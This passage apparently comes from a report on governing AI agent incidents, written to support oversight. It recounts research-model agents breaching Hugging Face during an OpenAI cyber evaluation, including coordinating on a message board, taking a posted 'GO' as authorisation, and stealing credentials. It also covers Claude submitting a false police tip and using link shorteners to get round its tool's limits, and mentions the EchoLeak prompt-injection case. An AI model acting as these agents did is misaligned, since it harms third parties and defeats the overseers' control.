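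Before the July runs, OpenAI could have worked out from its earlier results that no earlier model had solved 198 of the tasks. Somebody responsible for the evaluation could then have decided how long an agent should spend on such a task, given it a way to give up, and had those runs watched more closely. Instead, agents got a very large budget and a goal that many of them probably could not reach. Removing the tasks would have been a poor solution, because nobody has shown that all 198 are impossible, and a task that every earlier model failed is a good way to detect a new ability.

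### The breach and its discovery, 8 to 20 July

METR reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the new board from 8 July and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They had already found a way to produce the flags, and were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym's scoring worked in case the scorer checked how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

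On 10 July, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials on the internet and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Nobody at OpenAI knew. The company's monitors of model reasoning did not cover these evaluations, and no automatic system was authorised to end a run. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but staff also received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue.

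The agents improvised their own system of authority. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the task covered only the exercise's own target. It waited until another agent posted "GO" on the board, then reasoned that "authorization" had arrived. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. No agent had the authority to approve or forbid these actions. A harness should therefore accept a change of scope only through a channel that agents cannot write to, and never on the basis of a message in the prompt.

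Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). It disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials connected with the package service. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI credential store and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

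On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learnt that it had already replaced two of them after it was breached. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved and made this public the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had therefore gone a week without knowing about the breach. Forlini adds that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how clearly it stated their scope.

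Shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported stopping all workloads that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still receiving a little traffic.

### OpenAI's remedies and the gaps they would close

OpenAI's plan includes better sandboxes, wider monitoring and changes to training, but a large part of it is about who has authority. In August, the company said several of these changes were still in development.

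| Remedy | Earlier moments it addresses | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers, which list behaviours that staff must escalate, such as getting round a boundary or coordinating without permission | Late May and 27 June, when staff saw this behaviour and nobody stopped it | Staff recognising dangerous behaviour that is not on the list |
| A list of teams that must join a response | 5 July, when leaders did not know about the message board | The teams passing on what they saw in earlier incidents |
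| Named decision rights for pausing, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart | 27 June and 7 July | Holders who can refuse a restart when a release date is close |
| A pause whenever staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | 27 June and 19 July | A strict definition of a false alert |
| Central tools that stop runs by workload, type of agent or task | 19 to 29 July, when shutting down took ten days | A complete list of what is running |

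The 30-minute rule is the easiest to check against the record. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have paused the runs by about 12:33 after the alert of 19 July, roughly two hours before the earliest theft of secrets that day in OpenAI's timeline, at 14:43.

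This assumes that staff would have classed the alert as severe. OpenAI says it had no sign at first that the activity was connected to Hugging Face.

Whether the rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June depends on what "false positive" means. The responders' investigation had a correct explanation for the alert, so they might have closed it as a false positive. Under a strict reading, an alert is false only if the activity did not happen or was within scope. By that reading, the 27 June alert was true and the run should have stopped. OpenAI should spell out the strict reading, because responders will again be tempted to answer an alert with "it's just the cyber evaluation".

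Thirty minutes is also too slow to stop a deletion that takes seconds, though it suits an intrusion that takes 13 hours to spread. OpenAI says it is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. That would matter most at night and at weekends. 19 July was a Sunday, and the package service had crashed on a Saturday that was also a US national holiday.

Who decides whether to notify outsiders matters to those outsiders. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw, as is standard practice in computer security, but it had no comparable routine for telling anyone that its models were carrying out attacks. It introduced one in September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such behaviour and came with six reports. By late October, its monitoring had several automated layers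 followed by a human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

### Gaps that recur across organisations

The same few gaps appear at organisations of quite different sizes and purposes, which suggests that the gaps come from how people divide work.

A control can go unchecked when each of two partners thinks the other has checked it. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a misunderstanding with the partner that built its evaluations left the internet connection open. A contract that says only that the environment will be isolated can make this worse, because both sides can then believe that nothing more needs to be done. It would be better to name one party as the control's owner and have the other test it, because sharing the responsibility equally would recreate the problem.

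Another is an accepted risk that nobody reconsiders as models improve. AISI's outdated judgement about open internet access is the clearest case, because AISI had explicitly accepted the risk. OpenAI's settings for the package service also reflected an earlier view of the threat. A review triggered by a larger model or a public release might still have come too late for OpenAI, because the research model that led the attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol and was never meant for release. It differed in its training, which aimed to make it more persistent and better at working with other agents. Accepted risks should therefore also be reviewed when a developer changes how it trains a model.

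Organisations also hold research systems to a lower standard than products. OpenAI's customers used models with safety classifiers, a system prompt that encouraged them to stay within bounds, and an automatic reviewer. The agents in the July evaluations had none of these. OpenAI later found that using the harness and system prompt from its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

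Part of this difference was deliberate, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability to attack. But OpenAI could have kept the monitor with every other safeguard off, because a monitor that only observes does not interfere with that measurement, at least if the model has no information about it.

OpenAI had also shown that it could be cautious with an unreleased model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model used by a limited group of OpenAI staff. After noticing new kinds of failure, OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. It restarted the model after the failures had been explained, an order that the cyber evaluations did not follow.

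### Deployments that nobody listed: METR's own incidents

An organisation cannot assign an owner to a system it does not know about. In August 2026, METR (2026) reported two security incidents it had experienced earlier that year. In both, the attackers were outsiders, not agents under evaluation, and METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that held one of METR's keys for using public AI models. The researcher had deliberately made the server available on the internet behind a login page, but a flaw in the application, which the researcher had built largely with AI, silently switched off the login. An attacker found the site, got an agent on it to reveal the key, and used the key for three weeks. The credits the attacker used would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given them to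 METR for free.

METR explains why nobody noticed. Its staff were used to very high usage and odd error messages, because large evaluations produce both. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit the provider's limits. And since METR wasn't paying, there was no bill to question and no spending limit on the key.

The server was outside METR's infrastructure, so METR's infrastructure controls could not have covered it. METR did limit the damage in one respect, because the researcher had no access to sensitive data or unreleased models, and so neither did the attacker.

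In May, METR learnt from a tip that attackers were targeting it. It turned off nearly all its public services, and internal access to sensitive data, while it investigated. During the same period, it had accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. A bug made it possible to read unpublished data, and somebody had put records from sensitive models into a database that should have held none. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same entry point in passing but apparently missed the bug.

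METR had taken this entry point down in its first response, then put it back up a few days later without noticing the bug. OpenAI's restart on 7 July had much more serious consequences, but both organisations brought a system back before they understood everything that was wrong with it. The engineers who restore a service are usually under pressure from people who need it, so somebody else should be responsible for the check before a restart.

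METR treated both incidents as near misses and now requires researchers to get a security review before they put an application on the public internet. It also tightened its rules about keeping its credentials on outside machines, added spending alerts to keys where it could, shut down old infrastructure, separated its public applications from its internal systems, and hired a security lead.

A review works only if researchers ask for one. The firm could search more actively for unlisted agents by starting with credentials, because every agent needs access to a model and usually to something else. If each key has a named owner and a stated purpose, the firm has reason to investigate when a key is in use while its owner is on holiday. OpenAI found an extra version of the research model on 29 July, which suggests that even a company searching urgently for its own models can miss one on the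 first pass.

### Whether stopping on alerts would halt research

Researchers may reply that a laboratory that stopped for every alert would never finish anything, because most alerts are harmless, large training runs are expensive to interrupt, and safety research needs the same computers. This is partly right, and OpenAI's experience gives an idea of the drawbacks of both stopping a run and letting it continue.

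After the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* indicates that frontier training was resuming in late October. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the incident and partly because it had found signs that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyber abilities.

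Pausing a run is justified if p × L > C, where p is the probability that the problem is real, L is the loss if it is real and the run continues, and C is the loss from pausing. Suppose a proper investigation on 27 June would have stopped ExploitGym for two days. Even if the loss per day had been as large as in the later training pause, C would be 2 and L at least 14, measured in days of that pause, so pausing would have been justified at any probability above 2 ÷ 14, or about 14%. One evaluation is much smaller than the training of a company's latest models. If the loss per day were a tenth as large, the threshold would fall to about 1.4%.

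These figures leave out the larger run that OpenAI put on hold, the rebuilding of its systems, and all of Hugging Face's losses. They are also based on the assumption that the incident caused the whole two-week pause. But the responders on 27 June already knew that agents were using a shared service to reach other machines, and the probability that this was a real problem was surely far above 1.4%.

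A general rule for pausing runs has to account for how often alerts occur. Suppose a laboratory has 100 runs going at all times, or 16,800 run-hours a week, and its monitors page staff 20 times a week. Staff establish that 18 of the alerts are false, each within 30 minutes and without pausing any runs. The other two each lead to a four-hour pause. Stopping only the affected run each time loses 8 run-hours, about 0.05% of the week's total, while stopping every run loses 800, or nearly 5%. People are therefore more willing to use a shutdown tool that can single out one type of run.

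Monitoring may well cost more than pausing a run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, although this varies a lot between workloads. A laboratory that spends this much to find problems would waste most of the money if staff then hesitated to pause a run.

Stopping a run and letting it continue also burden different people. A pause delays the team running the evaluation, while much of the harm from the July runs fell on Hugging Face, which had no say. The executives in the Times report had a release date to meet. The right to stop a run should therefore belong to someone who isn't judged on meeting that date, and anyone who overrules a stop should have to record a reason and sign it.

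At the firm, the engineer on call could stop the coding agent at any time with a one-line explanation. Before it could restart, the owner of the affected control and the security lead would have to agree on what had happened. On most mornings that would take a few minutes, and the tickets could wait.

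## External duties: what standards and laws require

An organisation chooses most of its own rules about agents, but outside bodies also issue guidance, standards and laws, which differ in how binding they are. An organisation can ignore guidance without penalty. If it chooses to meet a certifiable standard, it pays an independent auditor to check that it meets the requirements. A law applies whether or not the organisation chooses to follow it, and a regulator or court can punish a breach.

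Guidance, certification standards and reporting laws also differ in the evidence they require. Nobody checks whether a firm has followed guidance unless a customer or contract requires it. To certify a firm under ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, auditors inspect its records and interview its staff. The standard's controls include keeping logs and separating development, test and production environments. Reporting laws require firms to report certain events to a named authority by a deadline.

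A certificate covers how a company manages risk, and auditors check only a sample of its work. In January 2025, Anthropic announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Its models still broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. The certificate did not rule this out, because it was not evidence that a particular test environment had no route to the internet.

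### Guidance on agents

NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for almost everyone else. Its least-privilege control limits users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the access their assigned tasks require. The firm's coding agent is clearly such a process. Other controls require organisations to deny network traffic by default and to keep logs that show what happened, when and where it happened, what the outcome was, and who or what was involved.

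NIST also publishes procedures for assessing these controls. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the control itself. For the deployment token, an assessor could read its list of permissions, ask its owner why the agent needs each one, and attempt a deletion that should fail.

NIST wrote this catalogue with conventional software in mind and is now adapting it for AI systems through control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance, tailored from a standard baseline. *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, an agent overlay might set the maximum lifetime of a credential.

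NIST has no control overlay for AI agents yet. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases, and its only overlay text is an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January 2026. NIST renamed the project in October, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

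Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy when they design it, and define checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and unexpected code execution. OWASP recommends running agent-generated code in a sandbox and keeping tamper-proof logs of tool calls.

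The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends giving each agent its own verified identity and short-lived credentials. It also recommends human approval for high-impact actions and makes the system's designers, not the agent, responsible for deciding which actions those are.

These documents agree on most points, which is some evidence that the advice is sound. But they rarely set measurable thresholds, so the firm could give its agent a token that lasts a week, call it short-lived, and claim to follow all of them. The documents may matter most legally after an accident, when a court or customer has to decide whether the firm took reasonable care and can compare its conduct with well-known advice.

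### Reporting laws in force and proposed

The EU's AI Act has two relevant reporting duties. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" and keep the model and its infrastructure adequately secure. Under Article 73, reports about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, go to national authorities.

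Providers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The code sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". After learning of an incident, signatories send a first report within 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

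California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
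- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework, which gives some force to voluntary promises. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach but has a shorter deadline.

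Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would go further. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. Moran had introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). That bill would let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers it covers.

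| Law or bill | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
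| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The same kinds of harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the main high-risk rules to December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
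| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Similar to California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with at least $500 million in revenue from models that cost over $100 million in computing | Sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from monitors, loss of control, ten deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days | Bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates | Evading oversight, circumventing safeguards, unauthorised access, dangerous capabilities and some near misses | 7 days | Bill |

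The Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency power to order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn the model's users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify its compliance. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for breaching an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

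Neither House bill is likely to become law soon, and the Senate has its own proposals. Senator Kennedy tried to pass a different shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026), but a single senator blocked it on 16 September (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). On 15 September, Stanciuc had found no timetable for a vote on any of three Senate AI bills (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Another draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It would also override state AI laws, which could remove the California and New York duties.

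The American laws and bills in the table do not apply to the firm with the coding agent, because it does not train models. Repairing code is also not a high-risk use under EU law. The firm still has ordinary legal duties. For example, if its agent exposed the personal data of customers in the EU, the firm would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

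### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these actions into four categories. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

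The form submission that attracted the most attention went to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, and denylists tend to leave gaps of this kind.

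The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on the Wednesday before the disclosure. That was 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police put the delay at two months and criticised Anthropic for it, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reports. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

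Probably no law in force required Anthropic to report the tip. In the EU, Haiku 4.5 was already on the market, so the duties in Article 55 could apply if it counts as a model with systemic risk. But nobody died or suffered serious harm, and the tip did not disrupt critical infrastructure. Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, does not fit either. The AI Act treats some police uses of AI as high-risk, but the Philadelphia police only received a message from Claude and were not using it themselves.

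Another item in Anthropic's disclosure, the commands that Claude ran on an outside server, probably comes closest to a reportable incident under the EU rules. The code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack that involves the model. But if the impact was as small as Anthropic says, the breach was probably not serious enough to require a report.

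California's law clearly covers Anthropic, which has published a compliance framework under it. But the tip falls outside all four definitions of a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and deceived the police, not Anthropic. Using link shorteners to get around a tool's limits comes closer to the fourth definition, because the limit was one of Anthropic's controls, but it would be hard to argue that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law was not yet in effect, and its similar definitions would probably have led to the same result.

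The Kill Switch Act would probably not have required a report. Haiku may not have met the bill's threshold of $100 million in computing costs, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and a random selection of live websites is not one. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so Anthropic could reasonably claim that its automated exercise qualified.

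The AI Incident Reporting Act would come closest. It covers behaviour in which a model attempts to circumvent safeguards or get unauthorised access to systems, with no minimum level of harm. It exempts behaviour elicited solely by an evaluation designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. Anthropic's exercise was not designed to make Claude misbehave, so if the Secretary of Commerce had designated the models involved, Anthropic would probably have had to report the server commands, the gated data and the link shorteners within seven days.

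Even this bill might not have applied to the false tip, because it covers deceiving "evaluators or operators" and the police were neither. No law or bill in the table, therefore, clearly covers the action that most upset the public.

### What the rules leave out

Most of these deadlines begin when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the tip and run from the event, Anthropic's report would have been due on 2 August. Because the deadline runs from discovery, Anthropic could have found the tip in late September, reported it on 7 October and still complied.

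Finding incidents can take a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after finding that its first search had missed one of the break-ins. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A company that never ran such a search would have had less to report, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery, on its own, gives companies a slight incentive not to look. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by also requiring developers to monitor every run that has internet access.

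Another gap is that some laws don't cover models a developer uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duties attach once a company places a model on the market, but the main model in that breach was an internal research model. The Kill Switch Act would similarly apply only to technology that a company makes available to others. California's law can cover internal models because its definition of a frontier model does not depend on release. It also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

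The exclusion for tests is harder to justify after the summer of 2026, when most of the serious incidents took place during tests. The Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the Kill Switch Act and says the bill addresses the problems the attack caused. But the attack began in a structured test of a model that was never for sale, so the bill's definitions might exclude it.

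Tests need some exemption, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour every day and regulators would learn little from thousands of reports about it. A better rule would exempt a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. An attack on a real company during a test would then not be exempt.

The laws in force also barely cover near misses. The police website's spam filter, not any control of Anthropic's, kept the false tip from wasting detectives' time. The AI Incident Reporting Act has a provision for harm that was reasonably likely and that only a third party's conduct or other luck prevented. However, it applies only if the harm would have seriously endangered national security or public safety, which a single false tip would not have done.

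None of the laws or bills in the table gives affected third parties a general right to be told. Reports go to regulators, and both House bills would exempt those reports from public-records laws. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to share a report with law enforcement, so the Philadelphia police might eventually have heard about the tip, but nobody would have been required to tell them. Anthropic says it notified each agency involved in the October cases and every affected party in its earlier incidents, and it briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies. Those notices were useful but largely a matter of company policy. Google, by contrast, had known about its model's intrusions for weeks before a newspaper asked about them.

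### Whether ordinary computer-security law is enough

People who doubt the need for new duties can point out that the law already covers break-ins, stolen data and insecure products. It generally makes no difference to a victim whether an intruder used an AI model or a simple script. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to give early warning of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, a much shorter deadline than the AI laws set. American authorities also have powers to investigate. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve documents.

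Private contracts can fill some of the remaining gaps. TechTarget reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for shutdown terms. A customer can negotiate terms that suit its own systems without waiting for Congress. More reporting laws could also have engineers spending the first days of an incident writing overlapping reports for several agencies. The sponsors of the AI Incident Reporting Act seem to recognise this risk, since their bill instructs the Secretary of Commerce to minimise duplication.

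Much of this law is hard to apply here because it depends on what a person knew or intended. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. The false tip closely fits that description, except that no person at Anthropic knew about it when Claude sent it. The main US law against hacking likewise covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, so a developer that expected its model to attack only a simulated company would have a strong defence.

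The Cyber Resilience Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has exploited without the system owner's permission. It is unclear whether a model trying to finish a test counts as a malicious actor, so a manufacturer could argue that the 24-hour reporting deadline had not begun.

Data-breach laws depend less on intent, but they put the main duty on the organisation that holds the data. When a Claude model read records in another company's database, that company could notify its customers only if it knew about the intrusion. The developer was best placed to know because it had the transcript. Contracts do not help either, because the Philadelphia police and the companies the models attacked were not the developers' customers.

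Supporters of the Kill Switch Act also argue that existing powers are poorly suited to emergencies. Lieu's office complains that officials had nothing better than an export law when they wanted two of Anthropic's models shut down because of their hacking ability. The example also weakens the supporters' argument, since the government did manage to act. But a law written for the purpose could set out in advance what evidence officials need, what they may order and how a company can appeal.

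Existing law therefore seems adequate for dealing with many of the harms but not for discovering them. The 2026 incidents support a fairly narrow new duty better than a broad one. A developer whose model enters a third party's system without permission, or sends a third party false information, should have to tell that party promptly, even if the model was being tested. The duty would apply however small the harm, because the third party can judge better than the developer what a false tip or a stolen password could lead to. Developers would report to regulators only the more serious cases and near misses that could have been serious.

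Complying would have taken one email for the Philadelphia tip, but agents visit so many websites, and so many will submit a form by mistake, that the volume of notices could become a problem. The duty could exclude trivial errors, such as an incomplete search request or a duplicate newsletter subscription.

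## Cause: reasoning from an incident to what should change

A company with 15 days to report an incident can usually describe what its agent did, but working out why can take much longer. Anthropic published an explanation of its summer incidents a week after it began looking for them, and withdrew part of that explanation in September. An organisation that acts on its first explanation may fix something that contributed little to the incident.

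### Trigger, contributing factor and root cause

The trigger of an incident is the event that sets off the harm, such as a ticket that the firm's coding agent cannot resolve within its limits. A contributing factor is a condition that makes the harm more likely or more serious, such as a deployment token that covers every service. A root cause is a condition that somebody could have changed and whose absence would have prevented this incident and probably others like it. Many incidents have more than one root cause. An investigator can always ask "why?" once more, so where to stop is partly a choice. It is sensible to stop at a condition that a named person can change.

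Blaming an incident on a configuration error leaves part of it unexplained. In the evaluation where models attacked a real company, the internet connection was open by mistake, but Irregular reports that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. The open connection doesn't explain why models went outside the simulation in a few runs, or why neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the connection was open.

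"The model misbehaved" is an incomplete explanation too, because a model that behaves the same way in a sealed environment harms nobody outside it. It also implies that the fix is retraining, which usually only the developer can do, so a firm that only uses the model would have nothing to fix.

It is better to begin by asking, for each control, whether the harm would still have happened if that control had worked. Often any one of several controls would have prevented it, so none of them is the only cause.

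### Layers and control loops

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. He separated active failures, which are mistakes with an immediate effect, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers may have created years earlier. An engineer who wrongly dismisses an alert commits an active failure, while a mailbox with no owner is a latent condition. The comparison can make defences look safer than they are, because a single cause often weakens several layers. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. If a shared cause also disables all three in 2% of cases, the rate becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. In Anthropic's incidents, the shared cause was probably the belief that the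 test environment was closed, which led to a false prompt and made live monitoring seem less urgent.

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that models based on layers or chains of events don't account well for accidents in which every component works as designed. She treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, either a person or a program, takes actions, receives feedback and relies on a model of the process it controls. Accidents follow when the controller omits a necessary action, takes an unsafe one, or acts at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time, often because its model is no longer accurate. The investigator maps the control loops from the software up to senior management, and asks what each controller's model was and why it seemed reasonable. This approach fits OpenAI's restart of its cyber evaluations in July. Leaders had received no useful feedback about the agents'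 message board, and they took a clean server as a good reason to go ahead.

### A framework for agent incidents

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (August 2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan adapt this tradition to agents and sort possible causes into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Possible example with the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the harness | Training that rewarded the model for persisting at any price |
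| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A ticket that needs a library the mirror does not hold |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | The agent treats a site it can reach as one it may use |

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two classes. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks as humans do. In their example, a coding assistant adds payments to a website. It might overlook a function that already exists (observation), or fail to recognise that subscribers need recurring bills (understanding). It might also build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (execution). Better search might help the assistant find the existing function,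 but would do little to stop it choosing to build its own card form.

Even the developer can find system factors hard to identify. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

Ezell and colleagues also specify which records an investigator needs:

- **Activity logs** of everything that goes into and comes out of the model and each part of the harness, with the model's reasoning and timestamps.
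- **System documentation and access**, including the exact version, its settings, a log of recent changes and, in serious cases, access to the model itself so that investigators can re-run the incident.
- **Tool information**, such as what each tool allowed, how the agent got access to it, what errors it returned and what state it was in before and after.

They recommend putting redacted logs, version numbers and basic tool descriptions in the incident report, and keeping the fuller records for investigators who ask. Deciding how long to keep logs is harder, because they contain private data and take up storage. In 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its policies. A firm that kept its agent's logs for only 30 days could not investigate an incident like Anthropic's break-in of January 2026, which Anthropic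 found in August.

Without such records, Ezell and colleagues could only partly explain EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft's office assistant. From public information, they could tell that a malicious email was a contextual factor and that the assistant's filters had not caught it. They could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the planted instructions as untrusted, or had recognised this and complied anyway. They also could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

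The three classes focus mainly on the agent and its surroundings, so they give little help when an engineer saw an alert but had no authority to act on it. Aviation investigators use an older scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation as a whole. The firm should likewise ask who owned each control and what that person knew.

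### A composite incident at the firm

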